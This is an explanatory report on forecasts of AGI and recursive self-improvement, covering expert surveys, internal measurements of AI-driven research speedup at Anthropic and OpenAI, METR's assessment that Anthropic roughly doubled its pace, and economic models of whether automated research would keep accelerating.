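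The panel's definition of AGI is closer to research, because it leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 at 80%. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Including the other 20% gives

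chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which is 60% overall. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median falls in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates their forecast.

When a question has no obvious test, a survey can ask when a panel will agree on the answer, but the responses are easy to misread. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that description at the end of 2030. An expert could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose it, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement,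 *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's fourth wave, in late 2025, covered AI research and development. The main results in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concern indirect signs of automation rather than a date for it. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and junior hiring at large technology companies to stay near its current low. Both could happen for reasons unrelated to RSI, such as a stock market bubble.

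### Would automated research speed up progress?

In an early round of the AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the odds at about even and 50% thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These researchers largely expected AI to speed up progress, but less abruptly than the argument requires.

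METR (2025) asked a more precise question in a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that progress would be three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029, so that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in those two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

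The eight AI experts gave a median probability of 20% that progress would triple by the deadline, and the ten superforecasters gave 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, so both groups still thought tripling was unlikely.

The deadline explains some of this caution, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If progress continued at its old pace that year, a threefold acceleration over the two years would require five years' worth of progress in 2028. The experts did think that acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters doubted it even then.

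The two groups differed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events.

METR calls the results only suggestive. Just one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR invited some of them for their experience forecasting AI rather than building it. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic uses a different measure and starting period, so it doesn't settle the question.

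### Forecasts that events overtook

Critics of the AI-authors survey have often pointed to its 15% response rate. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid respondents, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Where AI Impacts could measure a response bias that affected the forecast dates, the bias made them later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier median.

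The age of the October 2023 survey is a bigger problem. Its respondents had never seen a reasoning model or a useful coding agent. The median forecast had already moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year since the 2022 survey. A later round, in December 2024, asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

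The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published the forecasts, though a reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15. In the eighth wave, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

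Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But most forecasters had been right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. They were most wrong about how well AI would do on tests, and doing every office job takes more than high test scores.

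*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025, although not all of the specialists worked on AI. When AI experts and superforecasters in the institute's panel disagree, the experts tend to predict more progress, which would make them look more skilful in any period when AI advanced quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to check whose probabilities deserve trust.

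Governments may also change these dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to such a restriction but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

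### Twenty years apart

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The gap is easiest to see for AGI, where the definitions are fairly similar. Amodei's "country of geniuses" and the panel's AGI both cover work that a person can do at a computer. In February 2026, Amodei expected his version within one to three years, between 2027 and 2029. Two months later, the experts' median forecast was 2050, 21 to 23 years later than his. Hassabis gives even odds of AGI by 2030, 20 years before the experts' median, even though his definition requires the creativity of the greatest scientists.

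A gap remains even after correcting for the leaders' optimism. If Amodei's three-year forecast took nine years to come true, the slowest rate in Todd's comparison, his system would arrive in early 2035, 15 years before the panel's median. The experts gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Some of the difference comes from how the panel's question defines AGI. A system counts only if it is on sale, costs at most five times as much as a person and has convinced most of the panelists. A model that a lab kept for its own research would not count, even if it did all of that research, and many of the people Field interviewed expected labs to keep such models to themselves. Full RSI could therefore begin years before AGI as the panel defines it without either forecast being wrong.

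The rest is a real disagreement, though not simply one between executives and researchers. Most of the lab researchers in Field's interviews saw a clear path to automated AI research, as their employers do. They might well have given dates closer to Amodei's than to the panel's, but they were not asked for a year.

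## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders who forecast RSI have to guess how much AI already speeds up research at AI companies. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from inside their own companies, and METR has spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Lines of code and hours of agent time are the easiest to count but the least informative about research. How fast a company's models improve is much closer to what forecasters want to know, but measuring it requires data that Anthropic has mostly kept confidential.

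### Lines of code and hours of agent time

By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That share doesn't measure whether engineers finish more work than before, so the volume of code matters too. Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not only suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

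Most of this is extra code. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the 20% written by engineers would still be 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the company gained a more reliable system rather than four years of research. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

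OpenAI measures how long its agents run as well as counting code. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June they had run for less time than people worked. A day an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to this figure as a day in which it finds an improvement. The figure is also an average, and use varies widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

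OpenAI also sorted the output of its "research intern" agents by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. However, the company's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

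Computing power seems to be scarcer at OpenAI than agents' time. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model to high-security research environments, and computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers quickly moved most of it to training on other models, which rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the fall.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that agents succeed more often than they used to. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, work that would normally take two to three days. However, Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge which sessions succeeded. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier,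 and leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. If agents fail most often where the outcome is hard to check, the published success rates are too high.

### What eight times the code is worth

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to calculate how much more research eight times the code represents. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as reading, thinking and discussing results:

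research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and no change in the other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The other work could instead be a strict bottleneck, meaning that code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on each. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and double it, so they would have a use for twice as much code but not for eight times as much. Kwa therefore reasons that if researchers spend their time sensibly, the amount of code they produce is evidence that the code is useful. His estimate stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how far code can substitute for other work.

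The calculation treats a line of code written by AI as equal to a line from 2024, and Kwa gives several reasons why it may be worth less. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and about 2.1 times as much research. People also ask for programs that they would never have bothered to write themselves. Nate Rush, also of METR, suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines as a person and that about half the code might have very little value. In that case:

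- useful code: 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as much
- research output: √2.7 ≈ 1.6 times as much

Kwa still thinks that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and that 2.5 times is a reasonable central estimate. The timing supports him to some extent. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Wordiness could explain that rise only if the models had become more than three times as wordy in six months. Low-value code is harder to rule out, because people are more tempted to produce it when coding takes less effort. Kwa is also estimating uplift, and the pace of progress usually changes less than uplift does.

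### Asking people and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, and Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average answer had reached about 12 times for the company's best internal model. Staff gave those answers by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

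METR had reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and decided at random which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. But it still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

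METR's next experiment had results that were more favorable to AI but less reliable. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR (2026) called the data very weak evidence of how much had changed, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

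Suppose AI cuts one developer's time by 60% and another's by 10%. The first has more to lose by working without it, and so doesn't join the trial. The trial then measures a saving of 10%, although the average for the two is 35%. METR had also lowered its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It could also no longer time tasks reliably for developers who used several agents at once, because there is no obvious way to divide an hour spent supervising three agents on three tasks.

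Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because the people AI helps most are the least willing to work without it. The results are also weak evidence about frontier labs, whose staff have better models and far more computing power than open-source developers.

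### Choosing the next experiment

Faster coding would do little for full RSI if AI couldn't decide what to try. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability using sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed a model the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

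Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean a model has better judgement than they do. Comparing one model with another is fairer, although with 129 cases, chance alone could shift each score by eight or nine points.

Many of the researchers Field interviewed in 2025 expected that coming up with ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. Anthropic treats its result as an early signal that AI is getting better at the judgement calls in research. But in November 2026 METR's staff judged that none of the models' designs for new evaluations were useful. The two results may differ because the tasks were different. In Anthropic's test, a researcher has already chosen the problem and done some of the work, and the model only has to suggest the next step, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to work out what is worth measuring.

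Anthropic saw a similar division of labour when it gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

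### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All this help matters for RSI only if it produces better models sooner. METR tried to measure whether it does in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

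The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

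where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Benchmarks that overlap in time link old models to new ones, so analysts can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two took few of the same tests.

METR dated each Anthropic model by when most of the company's employees got access to it, so that released and unreleased models could be put on the same timeline. From October 2025, the models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

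The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of tasks. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the growth rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Capability has no natural unit like the metre, so the growth rate may double on one version of the scale and barely change on another.

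When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding was about well-specified tasks. Companies can most easily train models and check their answers on such tasks, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to work without clear answers.

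METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

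Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, made a rough check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculated that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, and noted that Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12. The two figures are close, but hers depends on rough assumptions and theirs comes from an emoji poll. The staff's figure is also four times Kwa's estimate for the spring. Both estimates could be right if uplift rose very quickly over the summer, or if AI was also helping a great deal with work other than code.

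### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material, but not what the material was. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they can't see why METR gave AI 80% of the credit or how it analyzed bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR concluded nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

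The hidden evidence may not have settled the question even for those who saw it. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

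METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's own account. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, so METR didn't fully control what it examined.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

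A lab can also speed up by adopting a better training method. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that dates from 2024, argues that this may have happened at Anthropic. The pace of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models and the training method behind them. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents of the time were too weak.

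Epoch AI provides some support for the first half of this argument. Its researchers fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. They found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

If Anthropic caught up on a training method, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, then slow down once the company can't devote a larger share of its computing power to that method. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep increasing. A year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish between the two explanations. METR's own account partly combines them, giving other factors a large role in late 2025 and AI most of the credit a year later.

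Much of the change may instead have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well if Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, brought a jump and scores then rose 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's assessment rules out a jump with no later acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks one could defend a jump without acceleration using public models alone, but not after adding the unreleased ones, which helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace has now doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

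With so few models, the estimated speedup also depends heavily on the starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Mythos Preview, gives two estimates from the same scores. Growth is 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with the next model in the series, Opus 4.6. With the later starting date, the Mythos jump determines almost the whole trend.

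dprkay raises two doubts about the index as well. Researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks, which could produce straight lines on a graph whether or not underlying progress is steady. The error bars are also wide enough that the acceleration could be partly noise that happens to match what people already expected.

### The risk reports and the factor of two

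In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public.

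METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR's autumn findings fit that description, because people at Anthropic were still in charge of the research.

Anthropic's August risk report did address partial acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the public version, AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

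| Date in 2026 | Document | Effect of AI on Anthropic's pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview (the technical report published with the model) | "Well short" of a sustained doubling | Anthropic |
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than double | Benzinga |
| August | Private risk report | Just under double, possibly more | Brinsa |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
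| November | METR's assessment | About double, mostly because of AI | METR |

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the figure roughly two. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, but outsiders could not have known how close that estimate was to two.

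A difference that small matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra says Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

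METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

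## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

People who accept METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of progress can still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating. They may expect each gain to bring the next one sooner, until years of progress fit into months, or they may expect AI to give research a large boost before progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. The disagreement is about how much research it takes to keep improving AI software and how much extra research better software makes possible. Economists put both quantities into one equation.

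### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be research effort. A standard equation from the economics of innovation is

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software quality. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as quality improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of quality cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research effort rises.

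While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, R depends on A. Software that needs half the computing power lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If the software makes models more capable instead of cheaper, the link is less certain. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research effort still rises in proportion, but call the assumption potentially questionable. With R equal to A, the equation becomes

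growth rate = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

As software improves, progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. The table shows both cases with β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Months needed if λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
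| Second | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Fourth | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Fifth | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| All ten together | 45 | 100 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the accelerating case, progress is then only twice as fast as at the start, which few people would call an explosion. In the fading case, the same improvement still arrives in a little over eight years. So values of r just above and just below 1 would look much the same for years.

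If progress in the accelerating case never slowed, the software would become infinitely good in about seven and a half years. That can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and computers have a maximum speed. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to fall below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how much better AI could get before then.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

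Researchers can estimate r from data on the years before automation. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, r is 1 if effort has to double each time quality doubles, and 0.5 if effort has to quadruple.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The efficiency of training language models had doubled about every eight months, and that of running them about every four, so they settled on six months for both. Using the number of human researchers as their measure of effort, they found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1. They held computer hardware fixed to see whether software alone could sustain the loop. They concluded that if it could,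 the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

Chan and colleagues calculate the acceleration from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

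That figure is uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, but progress should less than double because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill counted only people named on published papers, which may miss many contributors.

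Growth in computing power may also have inflated the estimates. Some improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains when computing power is high but relatively small gains when it is low. Part of what looks like progress in software may therefore have depended on growing computing power, and r would be lower if companies stopped adding more. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, and including them would raise r.

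### The parts that stay slow

The simple version of the equation assumes that AI does all the research. If AI makes only part of the work faster, the rest limits the gain. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes a share p of research work s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times faster. If AI did that 80% instantly, the whole would still be only five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

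The limit on the speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work, from ten times at 90% to twenty times at 95%, so automating the last few tasks matters much more than automating the first few. Bottlenecks don't rule out an intelligence explosion if automation keeps advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and three economists that reaches this conclusion for software and hardware research together. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

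Progress may come in bursts instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code achieves half of what the hardware allows, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Because such code is easy to test, agents may make very fast progress on it and then run out of things to improve.

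Amdahl's law also explains why uplift has to rise much more than the pace of progress. Suppose a company wants to double its pace. If AI helps with 80% of the work, the uplift on that work has to be 2.7. If AI helps with 60%, it has to be 6. If AI helps with only half, no uplift is enough. Cotra's rough figure is that AI would have to make researchers ten times as fast to double the pace, which fits AI helping with about 56% of the work.

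### When experiments need more computers

Much of the work that stays slow is running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments. More researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of computers, by designing smaller experiments or thinking longer before they run one. If they can't, the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

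research output = the smaller of what the labour and the computers allow

A lab with enough staff to run 200 experiments a month and enough computers to run 250 could use AI agents to run 25% more experiments. Adding more agents after that would not increase the number, because all the computers would already be in use.

Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for the full training run by the same factor, and companies use the savings to train stronger models. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the full run. Then the compute for one full run is enough for at most a hundred informative experiments, however efficient the software becomes. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

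How far labour can replace computing power in AI research is unsettled. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. But some methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a company has enough computing power to use them.

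If labour can partly replace computing power, the gain from AI depends on how much labour contributes. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, by one estimate. Economists often use an input's share of spending to estimate its contribution, because a sensible company spends more on what helps more. If labour's contribution is also a third, an uplift of 4 would multiply research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If λ is 0.6, the pace of progress would be multiplied by only 1.6^0.6, or about 1.3.

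The supply of computers can grow. More capable models earn more money, and AI companies spend it on chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the software loop as the classic case and notes that many other parts of AI development could form feedback loops. These other loops are slower because they require new factories and power stations. People can also block construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

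Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a theoretical account of how the time between rounds of research could affect an intelligence explosion. A company can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

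### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so research effort doesn't yet grow in step with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating anyway, with no more people or computers:

returns to research effort × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better software > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first term is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

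They estimate that the actual gain is lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of 4, which works out at about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of 4 is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

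The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. One of the estimates they list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the returns to research effort are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, reversing the conclusion. But Kwa's central estimate, that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, gives about 6% per point, which is below both thresholds.

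An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest model, and the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself but could soon. Chan and colleagues agree that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

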